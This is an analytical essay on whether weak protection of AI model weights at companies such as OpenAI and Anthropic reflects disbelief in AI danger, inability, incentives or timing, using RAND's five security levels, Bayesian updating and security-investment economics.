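# Does weak security at AI companies show disbelief in AI danger, or inability to do better?

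## The security gap and the dispute over its cause

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warn that their products may become catastrophically dangerous. Their leaders talk about biological weapons, AI escaping human control, and even extinction. Yet none of these companies protects its models well enough to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Some observers hold that no private firm can reach that standard without government support. Others suspect that people who believed such warnings would have done much more to protect their models.

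### What a thief would take

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until it gives useful answers, and most of what they spend on data, computing and research goes into producing those weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND that supplies the vocabulary for this debate, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids the cost of training, but still needs computers and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

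A thief also escapes the developer's restrictions. A developer screens what users ask, blocks some answers, keeps logs and closes the accounts of people who misuse the model, but these controls run on its own machines. A stolen copy runs elsewhere, and whoever holds it can retrain it to drop the refusals the developer taught it. No one can recall a copy once it has leaked. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently, citing reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

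AI developers' safety claims now depend on their models not being stolen. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* points out that the companies are therefore assuring the public both that filters stop extremists from misusing the models through the companies' services and that security stops extremists from stealing the models.

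Weight theft is different from distillation and the loss of research ideas, though the three often appear in the same news stories. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported in September that US agencies had accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The rival gets an imitation, usually a weaker one, without access to the original weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats the loss of research ideas separately because a short conversation can be enough to give one away. Nobody can memorize several terabytes of weights, which is one reason security specialists think weights are easier to defend.

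### Criminals, spies and RAND's five levels

Criminals generally give up on a target that costs more to rob than it will fetch, but a state that has made one company its top priority has no such reason to stop. It reuses the hacking tools it builds, so each further attack costs little. RAND cited a US military budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and a remark by the then FBI director implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, gives a reported cost of about a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant. States can also bribe or blackmail an employee, get an agent hired, or tamper with equipment before it arrives.

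States can also do more with what they steal. In *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the theft he fears most, in which China steals a model that can do AI research, puts it to work, and wipes out the American lead. Few criminal gangs could run such a programme. The companies take the threat seriously enough to hire people to counter it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who says spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

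RAND's report turns this difference between attackers into a scale. RAND interviewed 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and the published record, it compiled 38 ways to get at the weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to planting job candidates and armed break-ins. RAND found real cases of most of these and included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to happen soon, or because several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

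Before listing the routes, the authors sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route would be for each class against an average technology company. Each class has a matching security level, defined as the protection needed to stop it.

| Level | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try every target at random |
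| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations, which the top states can mount over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here. Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably available only to the fourth or fifth class of attacker. A company can therefore stop every criminal likely to attack it without having prepared for any of these eight routes.

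RAND is more confident about the lower levels of its scale than the higher ones. It says an SL3 system will "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but that one could only "plausibly" claim the same for SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND also declined to say which level any given model needs.

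As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to people familiar with security reviews of the companies. The *Financial Times* reported the reviews, and *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarised them. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic conceded that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet withstand the most sophisticated state attacks.

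### "A recipe for failure"

That phrase comes from the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), where it describes asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a hostile state. In his blunt version of the inability explanation, security is weak because a private firm cannot reach the needed level without government help.

The case for it begins with the victims. Russian hackers read the emails of Microsoft's executives. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance files from the US government's personnel office, and American intelligence agencies have lost secrets of their own. If organisations with that much money and experience fail, an AI company a few years old will hardly do better. (The examples cut both ways, since several of the victims were governments.)

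Aschenbrenner also lists advantages that only a state has: the authority to vet employees intrusively and threaten leakers with prison, and the knowledge of state attackers that agencies such as the NSA have built up. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China, if it made the theft its first priority, would probably succeed even after an all-out private effort to stop it, and that getting the odds down to single digits would take, more or less, a government project. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but RAND reached a similar view more carefully. It wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since revised that view for one narrow kind of facility, which it considers possible to build today.

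Others emphasise coordination. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that brings together AI companies, chip makers, data-centre operators and officials to design SL5 protection. Its organisers say that reaching SL5 while staying productive requires more cooperation than the industry has ever seen. Brundage, who thinks the problem is solvable, says that companies are doing as much as they believe they can. He argues that none is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research would ruin any company that adopted it alone. Nor could they all require security clearances, because too many of their key staff are not citizens. He wants governments to lead and companies to share the costs, and he expects that at least the model weights could then be safe.

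Brundage makes a weaker claim than Arnold, about how much security a firm can adopt without losing ground to its rivals. A company that could protect its weights but would lose the race by doing so is unable only in a loose sense. Its case overlaps with the incentive explanation, in which leaders believe in the danger but underinvest because others would bear most of the harm. If companies are strictly unable to reach SL5, an outsider can't infer anything about their beliefs from weak security, because they would fall short whether or not they feared theft.

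### "They do not treat it as such"

The disbelief explanation is that security is weak because a firm's leaders do not really think their models are dangerous or soon will be. Few writers state this outright, and readers mostly infer it for themselves.

Someone who truly believed that a file they held could help kill millions of people, or give a rival state military supremacy, might not be able to keep out the best spies in the world. But they would take every lesser precaution, and take it early. They would check the backgrounds of the people they hired, let very few of them near the file, accept slower work as a result, and press the government for whatever they could not manage themselves. The difficulty of the hardest security measures does not excuse a company for failing to take the inexpensive and familiar ones.

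The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came close to this argument in March 2024, in a public quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that if the comparison held, one would expect to see security clearances, "constant internal surveillance" and hardened buildings with armed guards around the clock (Fortune, 2024). Instead, he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" at OpenAI, and he concluded that the government must nationalise the company at once. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) explains that he wanted no government intervention and was mocking OpenAI's case for keeping its research closed. He used lax security to discredit the comparison with the atomic bomb, but made no claim about what OpenAI's leaders privately believed.

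Aschenbrenner supplies better evidence but draws a different conclusion from it. The leading companies, he writes, say they are building the most powerful weapon America has ever had, "but they do not treat it as such". He describes a "mental dissonance" in which people at these companies, when security comes up, agree with a smirk that of course they will all end up in a bunker. Most of the companies, he says, have refused even basic measures that required any sacrifice. Yet he also notes their reported plans for chip factories worth trillions of dollars, which make sense only for people who expect AGI, meaning AI that can match humans at most tasks. He blames the weak security on startup habits and commercial interest. He agrees with both sides of the dispute in part, because he thinks companies cannot stop a state's best effort without government, but also that they have turned down protection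 well within their reach. These claims are compatible because they concern different levels of security.

Other critics also point out the gap without calling the warnings insincere. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that what the developers spend on security does not match what they say about risk. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety policies and judges them harshly, finds that the developers' published plans reach only SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful future models. It attributes this to competition.

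Doubts about sincerity are easier to find outside the security debate. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote, and in some cases before the industry existed. This is good evidence that they were once worried but weaker evidence that they are worried now, since a person can fear AI in general for twenty years and still think the model his company is now selling is harmless. It also does not rule out the timing explanation, that leaders think present models do not yet need top protection and plan to add it later.

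### Why the cause matters

New warnings from AI executives in September 2026 revived an old argument over whether companies are doing enough about the danger they describe, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts. Most people following that argument can't test a model or know what an executive believes, but they can see what a company does and what it gives up to do it. Precautions that require sacrifice are better evidence of belief than speeches, so a reader who finds even the easy precautions missing will reasonably trust the speeches less.

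Even if every AI executive were insincere, the models could still be dangerous. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably permanent.

The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If firms cannot protect their weights alone, they need help. Arnold wants the government to invest alongside them, and Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted in Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), would give them classified threat assessments. Ordering firms to do what they cannot do would achieve little. If they could do more and choose not to, they may not accept help, and compulsion looks more promising. Neuberger thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".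 *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares AI to pathogen research and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before deployment.

The most drastic remedy is a government takeover of the labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) starts from the premise that private American labs believe they are about to build superintelligence, then discusses the ownership, funding and counterintelligence of a national project. The proposal does not depend on the disbelief explanation, since a government might cite poor security as grounds for taking over even firms that believe their own warnings.

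## What each explanation predicts

Weak security looks much the same from outside whether a company cannot do better or does not care to, but the rest of the company's conduct should differ between the two cases. Two other explanations also predict distinct conduct. The incentive explanation is that others would bear most of the harm, and the timing explanation is that top protection can wait for later models.

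### Five kinds of conduct

| Conduct | Inability | Disbelief | Incentive | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable but unglamorous measures | Nearly all in place | Only what customers or the law demand | Cheap ones in place; those that slow research missing | Enough for present models, with work begun on the rest |
| Spending | High, and still not enough | What any software company spends | Up to what theft would cost the firm itself | Modest now, rising ahead of each stronger model |
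| Requests for help | Early and specific | Few, vague or about other things | For subsidies, and for rules that bind rivals too | For help that will be ready by a certain date |
| Use of help once offered | Prompt, even where inconvenient | Slow, or for show | Prompt where it costs no speed | Slow-to-build protection first |
| Binding rules or delay | Accepts both if nothing else will protect the weights | Resists both | Accepts them for everyone, refuses to go first | Accepts them once models reach an agreed level of danger |

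Whether a company takes basic measures, such as checking job candidates and securing staff laptops, is the best evidence for distinguishing inability from the other explanations, because a company can take these measures without an intelligence agency's help.

The speed a company gives up for security is more revealing than the money it spends. The richest developers are not short of money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But strong security also slows research. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes how a researcher under strict protection might not be able to take much data out of an experiment, in case it held too much information about the weights. She could discuss her ideas with fewer colleagues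 and see fewer results from other teams. She would also lose most of the newest models' help until the company trusted them, which will be a greater loss as models come to match human researchers. A company can therefore spend heavily on security while refusing the measures that matter most.

Asking for help is easy, and a company that doesn't fear theft might do it just to look responsible. Using the help is harder. If a company says it cannot vet its staff without the government, then finds reasons to delay when the government offers to vet them, inability becomes a weaker explanation. However, a leader who does fear theft might also delay because they distrust the government.

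Refusal to delay is also ambiguous. A leader who thinks AI is very dangerous may race because they think it would be even more dangerous in a careless rival's hands. But someone who races for the sake of safety has a special reason to care about theft. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that if thieves can immediately take a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer cannot put much effort into safety without risking its lead. The lead was supposed to give its developer time to be careful, which it can't do if a rival can copy the model. Racing is therefore a fair excuse for refusing to stop, but not for leaving the weights exposed.

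Under both the timing and disbelief explanations, leaders think today's model needs no heavy protection, but only the timing explanation predicts that they are preparing to protect later models. Arnold points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months, so anyone who sincerely plans to have top protection in three years must already be building it. A sincere plan would also follow the order METR gives, securing the weights before developing the more powerful model. Protection is needed before the public launch, since a thief can take a model as soon as it exists. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that security at the leading companies does not match the abilities of the models they already use internally. If so, the timing explanation is much weaker, although executives could reply that they consider those models less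 dangerous than the essay claims.

### Missing SL5 and missing SL3

A fact favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. RAND judged in 2024 that no private firm can reach SL5. If that is right, a company would miss SL5 under any of the four explanations, so someone who gave each a 25% chance before learning of the miss should still give each 25% afterwards.

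The conclusion hardly changes if SL5 is very difficult rather than impossible. If a firm doing everything it could had a 5% chance of reaching SL5, and the other three kinds of firm had none, a firm's failure to reach it would raise the probability of disbelief from 25% to 25.3%.

SL3 is different if a company can reach it alone. A company that was really trying should usually succeed, so failure is evidence that it wasn't. The strength of that evidence depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The numbers below are invented, only to show the arithmetic.

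| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of missing SL3 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 12.5% |
| Disbelief | 25% | 0.8 | 0.200 | 33% |
| Incentive | 25% | 0.7 | 0.175 | 29% |
| Timing | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 25% |

Each product is the prior probability times the chance of the miss. The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.6. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. I set the chance of a miss at 0.3 for the inability firm because even a company doing its best can fall behind when it doubles its staff every year. I set it at 0.8 for the disbelief firm, rather than 1, because that firm still has trade secrets to guard from ordinary thieves.

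With these inputs, disbelief is the most likely explanation, but the odds are still two to one that the main cause is something else. The miss halves the probability of inability but barely distinguishes disbelief from incentive, since 0.8 and 0.7 are nearly the same. A reader who considered only inability and disbelief, starting at even odds, would put disbelief at 73%, mostly because they had left out the other two explanations.

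The results depend on the inputs. Someone who starts out 55% confident in inability, with 15% on each of the other three explanations, ends at 34% for inability and 25% for disbelief. If SL3 is so hard that even a firm doing its best misses it 60% of the time, equal priors lead to 22% for inability and 30% for disbelief. Disbelief passes 50% from equal priors only if leaders who believe in the danger would usually meet SL3, whatever else held them back. For example, if the chance of missing SL3 is 0.2 under inability, 0.95 under disbelief, 0.4 under incentive and 0.3 under timing, disbelief ends at 51%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how a worried company behaves when protection is expensive.

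A second observation can help where the first does not. Suppose the same company asks for security rules that would bind it and all its rivals, and the chance of such a request is 0.6 under inability, 0.2 under disbelief, 0.7 under incentive and 0.4 under timing. Starting from the probabilities in the last column of the table, the request lowers disbelief to 15% and raises incentive to 46%. But a company that doesn't believe in the danger might cynically ask for rules too, expecting that they will never pass or that they will hurt smaller competitors more. If the chance of a request under disbelief is 0.5 instead of 0.2, disbelief falls only to 31%, and incentive is at 37%.

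The arithmetic also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but the same firm may be unable to stop a foreign agency, unwilling to slow its researchers, and late with its background checks. The percentages make sense only if the question is which cause matters most.

### When a believer declines to pay

Under the incentive explanation, a company can expect a catastrophe and still not pay to prevent it, because the company would bear only part of the loss. For example, a security measure might cost $1 billion and lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion in lost business, the measure is worth 5% of that, or $0.5 billion, to the company, which would therefore lose $0.5 billion by buying it. If the same theft would cost society $200 billion, the measure is worth $10 billion to society, ten times its price.

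The company's executives may accept all of these figures. They could double their estimate of the harm to the public and the private sum would stay the same, because other people bear that harm. If the executives weigh only profit, persuading them that AI is dangerous would not change their decision. A subsidy of a little over $0.5 billion would change it, and so would a law that made the company pay for the damage.

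But few people consider only profit. If the measure reduces risk by 5%, it pays for itself once the company counts a loss of $20 billion. The company already counts its own $10 billion loss, so it needs to count only $10 billion of the $190 billion that others would lose. It would therefore buy the measure if it gave others' losses slightly more than a twentieth of the weight it gives its own. On these figures, a company that believed in the danger would decline the measure only if it were almost indifferent to other people's losses.

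The refusal is easier to understand if the measure also delays the next model. Suppose the delay costs the company $5 billion in customers who go elsewhere, bringing the total cost to $6 billion. The company would then agree only if it gave outsiders' losses at least about 58% of the weight it gives its own. Many decent people would give them less. Society would still gain at least $4 billion, and more if the customers got a similar service from a rival.

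Anthropic has made it harder for itself to argue that it can ignore harm to others. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that Mowshowitz analysed, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of AI. Anthropic therefore can't give these other considerations zero weight, but the law doesn't specify how much weight they must get, so it doesn't settle whether the company must accept a costly delay.

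The example also counts the executives' own loss only in money. Some executives talk about human extinction, and one who expected a stolen model to kill everyone would expect to die too, along with his children. The gap between private and public loss narrows as the feared disaster gets larger and closer. The incentive explanation therefore works best for leaders who fear something short of extinction, such as an attack on a distant city or a shift in military power, or who think any single theft is very unlikely to end the world.

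### How much security is worth buying

Economists have a standard model of what a firm should spend on protecting information, and its best-known result is that the firm should spend much less than it stands to lose. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, start with a firm deciding how much to add to its existing defences. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing, and *L* the chance of an attack multiplied by the money the firm would lose. The expected loss is then *vL*. If the firm spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S(z, v)*, and the net benefit is

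[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*.

Because each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, the firm should stop spending when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb calculated this amount for two broad families of the function *S*, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%, and it is often far lower.

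In the first family, suppose β = 1, α = 0.00001, the loss *L* is $400,000 and an attack is certain to succeed without security spending. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of success and saves $200,000 in expected losses. Another $100,000 would lower the chance only to a third and save about $67,000, less than it costs. The best budget is $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

The 37% ceiling does not hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions. They had left that question open, and Jan Willemson settled it in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. He considered threats that a large enough sum can remove completely, or almost completely. Spending until such a threat is nearly gone can be worthwhile, and he built cases within the original conditions where the best budget is close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one requirement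 about the smoothness of the function, the figure could come as close to 100% as he liked. He added that nobody had shown that any of these functions, including Gordon and Loeb's original two, matched a real defence.

Gordon and Loeb's other assumptions fit an AI company poorly. They consider one period and one threat, so their model leaves out races and attackers who return with better tools. Their firm is indifferent to risk as long as the average result is the same. It also faces no fixed costs, whereas a real company cannot buy a tenth of a secure data centre and get a tenth of the benefit. The model counts only the firm's own losses, and Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend it for national assets or potentially catastrophic losses.

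The model is still a useful check on intuition about the commercial part of the loss. If a company estimates a 20% chance of theft and $10 billion in damage to itself, its expected loss is $2 billion, and the 37% rule caps its extra spending at roughly $740 million. The company's finance department would think that budget generous, while an outsider who compared it with the $200 billion at stake for society would find it absurdly small.

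In the second family, very exposed information is too expensive to defend, so the best budget for it is zero. With the same α and *L* as before, the firm should spend nothing when the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%. An executive convinced that Chinese intelligence will get in whatever he does might therefore decide not to spend on keeping it out. So the prediction that an unable firm spends heavily holds only if its leaders think partial protection is worth having. The same reasoning doesn't justify weak defences against criminals, whom a company has a fair chance of keeping out.

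### The market-failure argument

The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, based a policy proposal on the incentive explanation in its response to the White House's request for ideas on AI. It called the industry's underinvestment in protection against states a "clear market failure". It wrote that developers take the near-term risks to national security seriously but are racing one another, so a firm that paid for enough security to stop the best Chinese hacking groups would risk falling behind.

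The think tank's remedy was for the government to set up "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of AI computers drawing at least five gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power stations. The government would speed up permits, free up scarce equipment and help to finance power plants, and in return the companies would have to meet security requirements. These would start from existing federal standards, but the think tank thought those standards were incomplete against the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wanted the government to help directly with design, staff screening and test break-ins. A company that refused the requirements would lose the cheap power and quick permits, which would make strong security "a sensible commercial decision".

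This account is plausible, but it assumes that the developers are sincere, which is the point in dispute. Arnold also reports, without agreeing, the opposing view of those who want light regulation, that companies already have strong incentives because they too want to avoid technical catastrophes and Chinese domination. Both sides may be right about different attackers. A company loses heavily if a competitor or a criminal gang steals its most valuable asset, so self-interest should get it a good way up RAND's scale. Keeping out a foreign intelligence agency costs more and mostly protects the public. If so, the market failure explains why companies miss SL4 and SL5 much better than it explains why they would miss SL3.

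Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A company with no fear of AI could make the same race argument. The Institute for Progress's trade would distinguish worried companies from unworried ones better than any statement, because it would remove most of the commercial penalty. A worried company would probably accept the deal quickly, including the inconvenient parts. If a company still stalled, it could no longer use competition as its main excuse.

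### Whose belief, and what outsiders can see

These predictions treat a company as a single decision-maker, but people within it may disagree. The head of security may ask for twice what the chief executive will approve, and researchers who have never thought much about spies may persuade managers to exempt them from measures that slow them down. Weak security may therefore show only that the people who were worried lost an argument over the budget. Gordon and Loeb note that their model leaves out conflicts between senior managers and the head of information security.

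It isn't always clear even who a company's leaders are. According to its prospectus, Anthropic's seven founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, while a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. Dario Amodei's private opinion matters a great deal, but other people also help decide what the company does.

Outsiders also see very little of what a company spends or builds. Gordon and Loeb observed that firms book an inordinate share of their security costs as ordinary running expenses, so these costs are hard to pick out in the accounts. Companies also have good reason to keep the details private, and even METR, which wants more openness from developers, accepts that openness sometimes works against security. Newspapers report break-ins and complaints from former employees but have nothing to report when a defence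 works, so the public record probably makes security look worse than it is. Anthropic's complaint, relayed by Faisal, that RAND assessed it from outside may be self-serving, but it is hard to judge a company's security from outside.

Formal statements do not settle the matter either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This may not show what the company's leaders believe, because investors sue over risks left out of a prospectus and seldom over those included, so lawyers tend to include everything. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic for years, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the company's leaders are more worried than their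 prospectus suggests.

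## What a company can protect without a government

A missed security level is evidence about a company's beliefs only if the company could have reached that level. RAND's 2024 report gives a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to reach it. Each benchmark includes all the measures for the lower levels. The benchmarks are based on what experts expect to work, not on trials against a real intelligence agency.

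### SL3 and the threat from inside

An SL3 company has to worry about people who already have access, such as an employee with a grudge or a criminal who has taken over an employee's laptop. RAND wants the company to limit both who can reach the weights and what they can do with them. At most 100 people may run their own programs on the weights, through a channel that restricts how much comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. A researcher can copy the weights to another server because it suits her work under SL2, but not under SL3.

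Most staff can work without access to the model's weights, because software can run the model or train it on new data for them. A company can offer a short list of functions that its security team has checked, such as one that takes text and returns text. It can let researchers run any code they like on a server and cap the server's total output. Or it can let them use the weights freely in a closed room, on a computer with no outside connections, and make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

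The cap on outgoing data works because model files are so large. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leave. RAND advises companies to assume that the file is effectively at least ten times smaller, since a thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, but even a file one-tenth the size would take more than 28 years. The method would fail if much smaller models became dangerous.

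SL3 also calls for two independent layers of defence. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. The layers are meant to keep the system secure against unexpected attacks, such as one that uses a software flaw nobody has reported.

Much of the remaining list is staffing and discipline. The company checks the background of every employee and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. Two people approve any change to sensitive code. Personal devices get critical security updates within two days. The security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. An elite outside team, given employee passwords and the system's design, tries to break in.

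A company can do all this without a government. The SL3 list includes the federal rules that ordinary contractors follow when they handle sensitive but unclassified information. The inconvenience is probably harder to deal with. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals gives users full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rules. A company would have to rebuild those tools or move the work into the closed room.

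### Hardware limits at SL4, isolation at SL5

Leading state hackers may know of many unreported software flaws, so at SL4 the company stops relying on software at the most critical points. It enforces the output cap with hardware, such as cables of limited capacity, and applies it to every connection. Simple chips that cannot run arbitrary programs handle all traffic in and out. The number of independent layers rises to four.

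RAND suggests capping total output at about 5% of the weights' size a year, though it says the threshold needs more research. Its advice about compressed copies shows why. If a usable copy is a tenth of the full size, a thief could extract one in two years without exceeding the cap. The cap gives other defences time to catch the thief, and a company that feared a patient thief would set it lower.

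SL4 also adds confidential computing. A computer can store a file encrypted but normally has to decrypt it to use it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing decrypts the file only inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, the versions for AI chips were not ready for routine use and did not protect against someone who could tamper with the chip.

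RAND also calls for about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level attacks, and a programme for people with access to the weights that matches the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. Phones would stay outside, and the company would vet its investors. The security team would have what RAND calls "unreasonable" power to overrule product managers and executives.

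At SL5 the company keeps the weights on a network isolated from the outside world, except when it puts the model to use. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. Nobody works with the system alone. Armed guards protect it, and staff inspect the equipment for tampering about once a week. The company writes its own software or takes it from an exceptionally reliable source, and buys hardware only from suppliers that trusted experts continuously vet. Protection must match the US government's standard for Top Secret intelligence material, although RAND does not think the government has to certify it. The system has eight independent layers of protection, and if it breaks down, it stays offline until staff can repair it within the rules.

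A company that wants to use its model in a product needs a different kind of protection, because the product has to communicate with customers. RAND proposes a much larger version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key without revealing it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already keep their most important keys in these modules. The larger version would hold the model's weights and run the model inside it, but RAND knew of no existing example.

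### What money can buy

RAND sorts these measures by the attacker they should stop. Sorting them by where a company could get them gives a different picture.

| Source | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale now, or a matter of company policy | Nearly everything | Separate rooms, phone bans, capped cables, a bigger security team | Armed guards, paired access, isolated networks |
| Years of engineering | Some new research tools | Confidential computing that resists tampering; audited AI chips and network cards; secure replacements for common AI software | Sealed devices that can run a whole model; mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed |
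| State powers | Nothing essential | Counterintelligence support for staff screening, "if possible" | Lists of trusted suppliers, counterintelligence support, guidance from security agencies |

The bottom row is nearly empty until SL5. A company that misses SL3 can't blame the lack of a government partner. At SL4, its main difficulties are unfinished technology and the burden of working under strict rules. So the strict form of the inability explanation applies mainly to SL5.

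State powers matter more at SL5 than their share of the list suggests. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the research group Palisade, explained why in a talk in February 2024. A company normally tests its defences by paying specialists to attack them. The best state hackers are better than those specialists and can use methods that are illegal for a contractor, such as threatening people or planting spies. Without help from a state's own attackers, a company could install every SL5 measure and still not know whether it had reached SL5. Ladish added that hiring laws limit how far a private employer can screen candidates.

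A company can buy some of what a government would provide by hiring former intelligence agency staff, who bring their skills with them. But they cannot bring current secret information about what foreign agencies are planning, or the legal powers they had in their old jobs.

### "Currently not possible"

RAND judges that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and that realising all its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic cited this assessment in 2026 when it turned one of its security commitments into a recommendation for the whole industry.

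RAND wrote the first part in 2024 about the technology of the day. It explained that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, so some of the SL5 measures still had to be developed. But RAND had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might turn out to be infeasible, and it thought engineers could build the ones that remained.

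The second part is also weaker than people suggest when they cite it as proof that companies are helpless. RAND says only that government help is "likely" to be needed, and only for the complete list of measures. A company that adopted all but the few measures that need a government would still be much harder to steal from than any AI company is today.

But RAND does not fully follow its own rule. It admits that "many implementation questions remain" about the sealed devices, including how hundreds of them might work together during training and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers. Some of those questions seem to require research, and even a finished SL5 system might not work.

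Ladish is more confident. He called protecting model weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because, unlike making AI systems share human goals, it requires no new fundamental science. Security engineers already know how to protect most of the parts, but they still have to apply that knowledge to a very complicated system. He cited RAND's suggestion that some of the development might take five years, though he hoped that was wrong.

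He expected commercial incentives to get companies to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but he thought SL5 would need heavy government involvement. His argument supports the inability explanation where it concerns the attackers, guards and screening powers that only a state has. He also makes the familiar point about falling behind rivals, which concerns willingness.

An organisation can believe its secrets are worth protecting and still fail to protect them. The US government spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter and had strong reason to guard it. China still stole many of the designs by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and working its way from there to others.

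RAND judged SL5 "not possible" in 2024, which excuses a company for not having it then, but not for failing to start. RAND advised companies that might need several levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures immediately, while still finishing the easier ones. When a company started is therefore better evidence of what it believes about AI danger than when it finishes.

### The experts' disagreement

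All this assumes that RAND assigned the right measures to each security level. Its own experts' views ranged from SL3 being enough against any attacker to no measures being enough against a leading state's top-priority operation.

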